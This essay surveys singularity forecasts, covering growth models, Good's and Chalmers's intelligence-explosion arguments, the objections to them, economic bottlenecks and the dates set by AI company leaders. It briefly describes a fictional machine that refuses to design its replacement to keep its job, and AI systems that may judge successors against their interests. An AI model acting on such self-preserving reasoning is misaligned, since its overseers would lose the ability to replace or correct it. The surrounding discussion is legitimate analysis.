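He also tested the equation, and it did not predict growth well. For each date from 1600 onwards, he fitted the model only to earlier data and checked where the real figure for that date fell among the simulations. If the model were right, the real figures would be spread evenly from low to high percentiles. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, so the Industrial Revolution raised growth far more than the model predicted. All four figures since 1990 were in the low percentiles. The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity in other economic statistics and found most of them missing.

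A simple version of Roodman's curve has the world economy reaching $500 trillion in 2037, which would take average growth of about 11% a year from 2019. That is far faster than the growth of less than 4% a year between 2000 and 2019, when the economy doubled.

### Why thousands of years of data do not fix the date

Most of these studies use the same early data, so they are less independent than their number suggests. The main source is Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas of population history. Kremer took figures from it, DeLong from Kremer, and Hanson from DeLong. Johansen and Sornette used DeLong's output series, which Hanson had given them. The economic historian Angus Maddison, whose work is the other standard source, also drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the years before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over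 human history* (2023). In a passage that Roodman quotes, McEvedy and Jones acknowledged that some of their figures were guesses.

Estimates of early output are even less certain. Almost no records of income survive from before 1820. For one version of his series, DeLong assumed that the relationship between income per person and population growth had always been the same, and used population figures to estimate earlier incomes. A curve fitted to that series is therefore partly a second fit to the population figures, which themselves differ widely. For the year 1, Kremer gives 170 million people and Johansen and Sornette give about 300 million, while the 1960 formula gives 95 million.

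Better ancient data would do little to narrow down the date. If the infinity in the 1960 formula is moved from 2026 to 2076, the time left as of the year 1 grows by only 2.5%. The predicted population for that year hardly changes, so no estimate of the Roman world's population could show which date is right. The time left as of 1950 grows by 65%, which changes the predicted population greatly. The date therefore depends almost entirely on data from the last century or two, the period that Roodman's model fits worst.

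The usual way of drawing these graphs hides the problem. The horizontal axis shows the years remaining before the infinity on a logarithmic scale, so the stretch from 10,000 years to 1,000 takes up as much room as the stretch from 100 years to 10. The researcher also picks the date that brings the points closest to a straight line, so a straight line cannot confirm that date, though it does show that growth has sped up over the long run.

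The world economy now doubles in decades, whereas in the ancient world it took many centuries. This acceleration is good evidence against assuming that growth must stay near 3% a year forever, but it is not enough to predict the year, or even the century, in which growth might speed up again.

### Whether machines could take the place of more people

The best reply to the failure of 1960 is that the feedback loop broke at one point and AI could repair it, as the blogger Scott Alexander argues in *1960* (Alexander, 2019). More people used to produce more ideas, and more ideas fed more people. Once richer parents stopped having more children, wealth no longer increased the number of possible inventors in this way. AI might let people turn money directly into researchers.

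It takes about twenty years to raise and train a worker, and parents do not have more children because a company needs engineers. A company with capable AI could instead buy more computers and run more copies of the same program, and if those copies earned more than they cost, it could spend the profit on still more. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* discusses growth theories that fit the lack of acceleration since 1880 but still predict faster-than-exponential growth if higher output leads to more people. Machine workers could take the place of people in these theories. Roodman also regards AI as the most plausible route to another growth explosion.

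This is sound as an argument about what could happen, but it needs machines that can replace people in nearly all work. If machines did nine tenths of every job instantly and people still had to do the rest, each person could finish at most ten times as much work, and the number of people would limit growth again. The machines also need chip factories, power stations and raw materials, which take time to build or extract. When Roodman added natural resources to his model, output rose sharply, used up the resources and then collapsed.

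Even if the loop does return, the dates projected from past growth would no longer apply. Kremer and Roodman estimated how quickly people turned food and income into larger populations and new ideas. The speed of a loop of machines would depend on what a machine worker costs and how fast factories can produce more computers, which can't be learned from data on ancient Rome or the Industrial Revolution. Growth could take off before 2047 or after 2100, and then be much faster or slower than Roodman's curve. Open Philanthropy, the funder for which Roodman did his study, also published a report on explosive growth that bases its dates on forecasts of AI. The report cites a draft estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra of about an 80% chance that AI will raise world growth to 20–30% a year by 2100.

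## The view that self-improving machines will cause a sudden break

The growth loop that Kremer and Roodman studied requires workers of every kind, but an older argument depends on machines taking over only the design of better machines. This argument isn't based on a historical trend that could give a date, so its supporters have had to estimate their dates separately.

### Good's argument of 1965

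I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
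4. This would set off an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

The argument is weak where it moves from the third step to the fourth. If people built the first ultraintelligent machine, and it designs machines better than they do, it can probably build one better than itself. But Good did not say how much better each new machine would be, and there would be no explosion if the gains shrank quickly.

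Good answered two other objections. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by having children. Good agreed that a human-level machine would be uneconomical, but he thought that anyone who could build one could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. The second objection came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its replacement because it wants to keep its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

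His description of the machine fits today's leading AI systems fairly closely. He expected a very large artificial neural network that learned by positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does, and handled ordinary language with ease. He also suggested connecting the artificial neurons by tiny radio transmitters, an idea engineers have not taken up.

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument so that critics could see exactly which assumption they were rejecting. Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, distinguished three levels of ability. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

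1. AI will exist before long, unless a defeater prevents it.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, unless a defeater prevents it.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, unless a defeater prevents it.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long, unless a defeater prevents it.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. The conclusion is therefore consistent with a superintelligence appearing in 2050, in 2125 or well after 2200.

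A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motives. People may not want to build AI+, governments may forbid it, or the AI+ systems may decide that creating successors is against their interests. Chalmers thought motives were the most likely obstacle. When he discussed this at the US military academy at West Point, the consensus there was that the American government would not step in, because a foreign power might then build AI+ first.

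He gave two reasons for the first premise. The brain is a biological machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who have foresight should manage it faster. These reasons matter less now that AI systems can do a good deal of skilled mental work.

The second premise requires an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but nobody can extend that method to produce geniuses. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, since a more exact copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. The progress of the past decade supports Chalmers on this point.

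### The assumption that the gains keep their size

The third premise, the step from AI+ to superintelligence, depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers this the most crucial assumption in the argument. If it holds, a machine that is 10% more intelligent than its designer should produce a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself.

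The table shows how much the result depends on the size of the later gains. Each column starts from a human designer with an intelligence of 1, and the first machine is 10% better. In the second column, every later gain is also 10%. In the third, the gains are 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on. The last column uses Chalmers's own example of how the thesis might fail, in which each gain is half the one before.

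| Generation | Gains stay at 10% | Gains shrink slowly | Gains halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.25 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.33 | 1.21 |
| 49 | 107 | 1.55 | 1.21 |

With constant gains, the 49th machine is over a hundred times as intelligent as a human. If each gain is half the previous one, no machine gets more than about 21% above the human level. With slowly shrinking gains there is no ceiling, but a hundredfold increase would take about 6 × 10^19 generations. Supporters therefore can't establish that there will be a sudden break just by showing that machines could always design slightly better machines.

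Chalmers needs the thesis to hold for only one type of AI system, and for perhaps a hundred generations. But his evidence for it is a single comparison. He suggests that Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance.

The thesis also doesn't specify how long each generation takes. If each took ten years, 49 generations would take 490 years. Chalmers therefore adds that AI+ systems would run on much faster hardware than brains do. He cites Yudkowsky's 1996 argument that if computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and computers do the work, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, so the infinite series ends after four years. Ord shows that growth to infinity requires the time for each round to fall rapidly towards zero. That seems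 unlikely when a round includes building a chip factory, which takes years however fast the designers think. Improvements to software alone could come much faster.

Another difficulty is that intelligence has no agreed unit. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. He offers an alternative based on programming ability instead. If better programmers can create AI systems that program better still, programming ability would increase rapidly, and so would any other ability that rises with it, such as scientific reasoning. This version suits the AI systems of 2026, whose programming has improved very quickly. It doesn't settle which other abilities would follow, which Chalmers calls a substantive open question.

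### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He objects only to the growth that is supposed to follow.

Thorstad points out that even exponential growth is often too slow for a sudden break. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and at one doubling every two years it would take 20. Most supporters therefore assume hyperbolic growth. In a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity after 18. Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. The claim will seem less extraordinary to people who expect the long historical acceleration in world output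 to resume.

Thorstad's main evidence is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, chip research became 18 times less productive, and companies kept Moore's law going only by using far more money and labour. Thorstad thinks AI researchers would face the same problem, because easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them.

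Thorstad is right that research gets harder in most fields, but this doesn't rule out an explosion. The outcome depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty. Suppose each doubling of AI ability requires 1.5 times as much research as the last, while twice the ability lets the machines do twice as much research in a year. Each doubling then takes three quarters as long as the one before. If each doubling instead required three times as much research as the last, it would take one and a half times as long, and progress would slow down. Thorstad acknowledges that some models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns.

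Bottlenecks and physical limits are a more serious problem for the view that there will be a sudden break. One slow part can hold back a whole process, and software may already be close to the best possible in some respects. Thorstad accepts that people could speed up the mining, building and power generation that new hardware needs, but he does not find it plausible that they could make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight.

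He also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs, which found that in each case computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. The number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

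The transistor example is convincing, but the chess and Go results are less clear. The Elo scale, which measures playing strength in both games, is logarithmic, so each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten. Linear growth in Elo points is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning. Progress in these games can look linear or exponential depending on the choice of scale, which is the problem Chalmers admitted.

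Thorstad's criticism of the Turing example is the most damaging, because Chalmers offered so little other support for the proportionality thesis. The example comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence about the 20th or 49th generation of machines. In using it, Chalmers also confuses intelligence with the ability to design. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers.

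*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* answers recent objections from academic philosophers. It concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly bring changes important for safety within a short time. Thorstad's objections allow for such changes. He argues against growth through many orders of magnitude, but grants that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only a little beyond present knowledge.

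### Dates that have passed, and one that has not

Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the 20th century. He gave this as his opinion, without calculating it. One failure is weak evidence against a forecast only slightly above 50%, but computers in 2000 were nowhere near surpassing people at every intellectual activity, so Good was badly wrong about the pace. In a 1996 essay, Yudkowsky used hardware trends to predict a singularity by 2021. He later marked the essay obsolete and stopped endorsing the estimate.

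Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 for greater-than-human intelligence has just over four years left. He also wrote in the abstract of his 1993 essay that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Nobody had demonstrated such means by 2023.

People may disagree about whether Vinge's prediction has come true even after 2030. Programs have beaten the best human chess players since the 1990s, but AI systems still do badly at some things that people find easy. Under Chalmers's definition of AI+, an observer would have to decide whether such an uneven system was more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Vinge also thought that greater-than-human intelligence could come from linking people closely to computers, which makes his prediction even harder to check.

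Chalmers was more cautious about dates than most supporters. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though he gave it a better than even chance before 2100. He thought the main obstacle was software and that hardware trends were a poor guide.

### Dates for AI that builds its successor

The more recent dates are mostly for an earlier event, the point at which AI systems take over AI research. In *Automating AI Research*, a newsletter post from May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave about a 60% chance that this will happen by the end of 2028. He put the chance for 2027 at 30% and did not expect it in 2026.

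Clark defines the event in two slightly different ways. At the start of the post, he describes it as research with no human involvement, done by a system that could "plausibly autonomously build its own successor". Near the end, he requires that a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time) be able to train a successor by itself. The second version is easier to check because someone could watch a model do it. Clark expected a demonstration within a year or two, but with a smaller model, because frontier models cost much more and require the work of many people.

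Clark reasons that most AI research is routine engineering. Researchers enlarge a system, find out what breaks, fix it and enlarge it again, and AI systems already do much of this work well. He doubts that they can yet produce radical new ideas, so he does not expect the event sooner. He adds that if it has not happened by the end of 2028, the current approach to AI probably has a fundamental flaw that people will have to overcome.

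If Clark is right, a model will have trained its successor by 2029, completing the first turn of Good's loop. That would not show that the loop leads to an explosion, because the successor might be only slightly better, or no better. Testing the proportionality thesis would still take evidence from many generations of models.

Clark also shows why Good's condition that the machine be docile becomes harder to meet with each generation. If a method for keeping AI systems to their makers' intentions is 99.9% accurate and its errors compound, its accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and 61% after 500.

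In October 2025, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that it aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. He warned that the company might miss these goals. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached the first. It defines the intern as a system that works under human direction on well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The automated researcher is supposed to carry out larger projects by itself. March 2028 is a target with no stated probability. OpenAI could also meet it while people still chose the research priorities, which would fall short of Clark's condition.

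### Claims that the singularity has begun

Some leaders of AI companies say that the singularity is already under way. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The event horizon is Vinge's idea of a point beyond which the future is unforeseeable, yet Altman went on to predict systems with original insights in 2026 and capable robots in 2027, which he could not have done past such a point. He described AI's help with AI research as a larval form of recursive self-improvement, but acknowledged that this differs from a system rewriting its own code without people. Most of the essay describes progress along a smooth exponential curve, with daily life changing gradually. This matches Kurzweil's idea of accelerating change, which involves no sudden break.

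Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, wrote on X in January 2026 that we had entered the singularity. He was replying to a post about how much programming one person had done over the holidays. Programming had become much faster, but that does not amount to superintelligence, and Musk did not say which meaning of "singularity" he intended. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has spoken more cautiously of the singularity's "foothills", which implies that the event is still to come.

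Clark also calls the rapid improvement in AI programming a "coding singularity", where the word again means accelerating change, but in one skill. He comes much closer to Vinge's meaning when he describes fully automated research as a crossing, still to come, into a future that is nearly impossible to forecast.

The claim that the singularity has begun is plausible under only one of the three ideas, accelerating change. Even in that sense it is not very informative, because people could have said the same during much of the industrial era. An event horizon would require minds more intelligent than any human's, and an intelligence explosion would require each generation of AI to produce a better one without the gains shrinking. AI systems now help to build their successors, but that is not enough for an intelligence explosion, because engineers have used computers to design better computers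 for decades.

The broad meaning can also make an old prediction seem correct. Suppose someone in 2005 predicted a superintelligence by 2045 and called it the singularity. If people in 2026 use the same word for AI that writes most of a company's software, the prediction seems to have come true 19 years early, although no superintelligence exists. A fair test must use the forecaster's original condition.

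All four men lead or helped found companies that develop AI, and such companies raise money from investors who expect rapid progress. Clark's post mentions a start-up, Recursive Superintelligence, that had just raised $500 million to automate AI research. This does not make their statements false, and they could notice a real change earlier than outsiders because they see new systems before the public does.

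It is hard to say how useful that access is. Most researchers interviewed for Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, published after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, thought that companies' best internal models were only one release ahead of the public ones. Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions at the research group Forethought, told Transformer that companies might keep their best systems private for longer once those systems did most of the research. Clark says he based his estimate mainly on published papers and products, so outsiders can check his reasoning.

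## The view that change will be large but gradual

Many economists and some computer scientists expect AI to change work and science greatly over several decades, without a sudden break. American economic history gives this view some support. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), which summarizes an essay by the economist Charles Jones, reports that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. Growth at that rate makes people almost twenty times richer in 150 years. Electric power, engines, antibiotics and computers all arrived in that time, yet none seems to have raised the long-run rate.

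Supporters of this view give three main reasons why the change AI brings may be gradual. Research gets harder as knowledge grows, the slowest part of any process holds back the rest, and people take decades to reorganize their work around a new technology.

### Research that gets harder

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves replied to Kurzweil with an argument they called the "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their main example, which is that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find in its neurons and the harder it becomes to understand.

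AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* describes three ways people could get the software for human-level AI: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought understanding the brain by 2045 would require science to speed up enormously.

This was a good objection to Kurzweil's reliance on brain research, but slow progress in neuroscience didn't hold back the developers of today's leading AI systems, who did not copy the brain. The brake matters more for whole brain emulation, which requires detailed knowledge of neurons.

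*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured the decline in research productivity across a range of industries, products and firms, treating growth as the number of researchers multiplied by what each one achieves. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad used this finding to argue against an intelligence explosion. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) gives the annual fall in chip researchers' productivity as about 6.8%. Companies therefore had to double their research effort about every ten years to keep Moore's law going, which they cannot do forever with human researchers.

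The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that this is hardly surprising. After 25 doublings, chips were some 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, and there was no reason to expect the next doubling to take the same effort as the first. If the 18-fold increase is spread evenly over 25 doublings, each one took about 12% more researchers than the one before. A workforce of machines might grow faster than that, so the evidence on chips supports gradual change only as long as the number of researchers grows slowly.

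In a passage that the essayist Gwern quotes, the writer Ramez Naam applies the same idea to the design of minds. He supposes that the difficulty rises with the square of the mind's intelligence, and calculates that an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

That figure doesn't follow, because the team had already built something twice as intelligent as itself. By the same rule, the AI would build a successor about 41% more intelligent than itself in the same length of time. But the next gains would be 19% and 9%, and no machine in the series would be more than twice as intelligent as the first. So Naam's conclusion that there would be no explosion still holds if difficulty rises as steeply as he assumes and each generation takes equally long.

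### The slowest step in the process

Suppose developing a new material takes 100 weeks, with 90 spent on calculations and 10 on physical tests. If machines do the calculations ten times faster, the project takes 19 weeks. If they do them a hundred times faster, it takes 10.9 weeks. Even instant calculations would leave the 10 weeks of testing, so the project can become at most ten times faster.

Economists call the slow step a weak link. Kremer, whose population model also points to accelerating growth, developed an influential version of this idea called the O-ring theory. It is named after the rubber seals whose failure in cold weather destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

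Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI. According to Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, they argued that bottlenecks might limit automation's effect on growth, but also noted that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. An example from Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, shows why the last step to full automation matters so much. Output per pilot doubles when an aircraft needs one pilot instead of two, and becomes infinite when it needs none.

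Jones and Tonetti calculate how much an economy would gain if some tasks became infinitely productive and nothing else changed:

output multiplies by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here, s is the share of the economy's costs that those tasks account for. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential and the gain is finite. The table shows the gain for two groups of tasks.

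| Tasks that become infinitely productive | Share of the economy | Gain if σ = 0.25 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those that software does now | 2% | 0.7% | 2% | 6% |
| All mental work | 33% | 14% | 50% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3. At that value, perfect automation of all mental work would raise output by less than a fifth. The gain would be much larger if tasks could replace one another more easily. The formula also assumes that the remaining tasks produce no more than before, but in practice many displaced workers would take up those tasks and raise output further.

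Jones and Tonetti also simulate how automation and research would reinforce each other. Their model incorporates Bloom and colleagues' finding, so when the stock of ideas doubles, it takes eight times as much research to keep it growing at the same percentage rate. If machines keep improving as they have across American private business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be at a constant growth rate.

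In one version of the leading model of weak links, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless people must always perform some essential tasks, income becomes infinite before 2060. This finite-time singularity comes only about a decade after Roodman's median date.

Even the slow version eventually approaches growth of 19% a year. The model's feedback strength, which works much like the exponent r in the growth equation, is 0.95, and growth explodes if this value exceeds 1. A small error in the estimates could therefore completely change the forecast for the distant future, though it would make little difference to the forecast for the next few decades.

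The historical estimates are also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks people had automated in each year, and used its answers to estimate how fast machines had improved. In private business, machines' productivity grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. When Jones and Tonetti halved the rate of automation that ChatGPT reported, that figure fell to 0.1 points.

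### Ways around the slow step

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) objects that the model spreads new ideas across all tasks, whereas companies have a strong incentive to work on whatever is holding them back. They may also find a substitute for the slow step. Car makers, for example, simulate many crashes before they crash a real car. If simulation replaced nine of the ten weeks of testing in the earlier example, the maximum speed-up would rise from tenfold to a hundredfold.

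Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model. Jones and Tonetti assume that the human population grows by 1% a year, but the number of digital workers would grow with investment, as in Alexander's repair to the growth loop. Adding them would remove the main limit on any work that people do through a computer. Coey admits that proposing such changes is far easier than building a model with them.

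These replies are convincing for many tasks, but explosive growth requires a way around every essential task. Digital workers can't rewire an old building or care for a confused patient at night, so companies would also need capable robots. Conversable Economist adds that AI will not create more land or natural resources. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that growth will speed up only after machines take over the vast majority of the weak links.

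The dispute is therefore largely about how soon that will happen. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but predicts that automation will come earlier and that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040.

### How long adoption takes

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for slow adoption in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which were major inventions. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products. They expect adoption to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A program that outperforms doctors on a test can't treat patients until regulators approve it, insurers cover it and hospitals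 change how their staff work.

People who hold this view use electricity as their main precedent. Thomas Edison was experimenting with electric light in the 1870s, but electrification took about fifty years to transform the American economy. Many factory owners first replaced a central steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit the work.

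In a follow-up essay in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Two months later they published a joint statement with the *AI 2027* forecasters, whose scenario has superintelligence arriving within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built a system with roughly the full range of human abilities, and that such a system would not be a normal technology if people built and deployed it soon. The prediction of slow change therefore depends partly on how long it takes to build that system.

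The best argument against this view is that software spreads faster than motors or power lines. Electricity required generators, cables and new factories, while anyone with a phone can use a new AI system the day it's released. Companies founded to use AI also have no old routines to change. But easy access doesn't guarantee heavy use. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that only 5.7% of working hours involved generative AI by mid-2025.

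Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that such disputes have more to do with people's ideas about history than with technical knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor treat earlier technologies as a guide to AI. Nordhaus doubts that a singularity is near, but thinks the comparison would no longer hold if one came. He argues that steam and electricity multiplied what workers could do, whereas superintelligent machines would replace human intelligence and could take over automating further tasks.

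### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus asked which economic statistics should change as a singularity approaches. In his model, growth accelerates without limit if information technology keeps improving and can easily replace other inputs, such as labour. He defined the singularity as the time when economic growth exceeds 20% a year and looked for six signs of it in American data up to about 2015.

| Quantity | Sign of a coming singularity | Result | Date implied |
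|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of replacing labour with capital | Elasticity above 1 | Unclear, close to 1 | None |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Failed | None |
| Capital's share of national income | Rising | Passed | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
| Capital compared with output | Rising ever faster | Failed | None |
| Information technology's share of all capital | Rising | Passed | More than 100 years away |
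| Productivity outside information technology | Rising, if official figures miss gains from computers | Failed | None |

The date of 2100 comes from a projection that Nordhaus himself calls primitive. In his simulation, growth exceeds 20% a year once owners of capital receive 80% of national income. Their share was about 40% in 2015 and had been rising by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000. At that rate, it would take about 85 years to reach 80%.

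He also tested whether people spend more of their income on the goods that become cheaper fastest. Figures for 89 kinds of goods and services since 1929 suggested that they spend slightly less, which slows total growth by about 0.1% a year. This supports the idea that slowly improving activities hold back the rest of the economy.

The failed tests are weaker evidence about later decades. In one of Nordhaus's simulations, growth takes about 70 years to go off the chart, so an economist studying that economy early on would find little wrong with a forecast of steady growth. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of the version he published in 2021, also includes objections that he used only a small amount of fairly recent data. One contributor says that this kind of economic evidence would suggest a less than 50% chance of a singularity by 2100, but would still leave a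 meaningful chance of one soon.

More recent data show a similar pattern. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows 12 indicators, including updated versions of three of Nordhaus's. In July 2026 the lab classed two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". The two strong indicators were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Output and productivity growth, which should rise most clearly in a singularity, were neutral.

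An indicator can count as "strong evidence" simply by continuing to rise at its old rate, as both of these did, because the lab compares it with its level in 2010 on the earlier trend. The lab also dropped Nordhaus's test based on the ratio of capital to output, reasoning that each machine would eventually produce more and more, which would make the ratio fall. One of his three failed tests may therefore be uninformative.

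### The long slowdown in productivity

The economist Robert Gordon is even more doubtful that computers will bring rapid growth. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argued that electricity, running water and the internal combustion engine transformed daily life in a way that could happen only once. He thinks later inventions have mostly improved communication and entertainment.

The figures Nordhaus compiled, some of them from Gordon, fit this account. Growth in total factor productivity is the growth in output not explained by changes in labour and capital. In the United States it peaked in the 1950s and has been much slower since 1970, averaging 1% a year between 2000 and 2014. Gordon's argument explains the past better than it predicts the future, because it cannot rule out another invention as important as electricity.

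Output per hour of work may now be growing faster. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, calculated that it rose by about 2.7% in the United States in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade (Fortune, 2026). He thinks companies are starting to benefit from their investment in AI. But CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* attributes the recent gains mainly to a fall in hours worked, unlike those of the 1990s, when output growth accelerated.

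Gordon and Brynjolfsson have a bet on the outcome. Brynjolfsson wins if output per hour in American business outside farming grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from 2020 to 2029. The result will show whether productivity has improved this decade, but neither result would be much evidence for or against a singularity. Even growth of 2.7% a year would double output per hour only every 26 years.

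### Predictions for 2050 and 2100

People who expect gradual change rarely state probabilities, but their view can be checked against future income and employment. If American income per person keeps growing by 2% a year, it will be about 1.6 times its 2026 level in 2050 and 4.3 times in 2100. At 2.5% a year, the figures are 1.8 and 6.2. The view also implies that most adults would still work for pay in 2050, although many of their jobs would be very different.

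Ten years of growth above 5% before 2050 would be strong evidence against this view, because 5% is more than twice the historical rate. Growth above 20%, Nordhaus's threshold, would refute it. If growth stays near 2% until 2050, Kurzweil's date of 2045 and Roodman's median of 2047 will have been wrong. Growth could still explode later, because in Jones and Tonetti's slow version, economies heading for explosive growth, moderate acceleration or near stagnation look almost identical for 75 years.

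The prediction for 2100 is therefore much less secure. It holds only if people remain necessary for some essential work, or if machines take over the last of it very slowly. Grace and colleagues' combined forecast gives a 50% chance that machines could do every job by 2116. If companies then used machines for all those jobs, no human weak links would remain, and growth in Jones and Tonetti's model would explode.

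## The view that such events cannot be dated

The forecasters described so far disagree about dates, but they all assume that today's evidence reveals something about the late 21st century. Some philosophers and scientists reject that assumption. Fisher and Severini call them strong skeptics and count among them the philosopher Margaret Boden and the economist Daron Acemoglu, who limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to the next ten years. The classic argument for this position comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who used it in the mid-20th century against Marxism and other theories of history.

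### Popper's argument

Popper's target was historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which people can predict its course. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, sets out the argument in five steps:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
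4. So there can be no theoretical science of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Historicism aimed at such a science, so it fails.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. If someone in 1900 had predicted exactly how antibiotics would work, that person would already have discovered them. Similarly, a neuroscientist could give an exact date for the first emulated human only by knowing what researchers have yet to learn about neurons. Popper found this step convincing but admitted that he had not thereby proved it, so he also offered a formal proof.

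However, predicting that people will discover something is different from predicting what they will discover. Chip engineers in 1975 did not know the designs of 2005, but they could use Moore's law to estimate how many transistors those chips would have. Vinge relied on the same distinction in 1983, when he argued that the singularity was more certain than the technical process that would cause it.

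Popper separately objected to extending trends, which is how forecasters usually have to date an unknown discovery. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that a scientific law applies everywhere, while a trend can change or reverse when the conditions behind it change. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because the solar system is isolated and repeats its motions, but human society is not isolated and does not repeat itself in this way.

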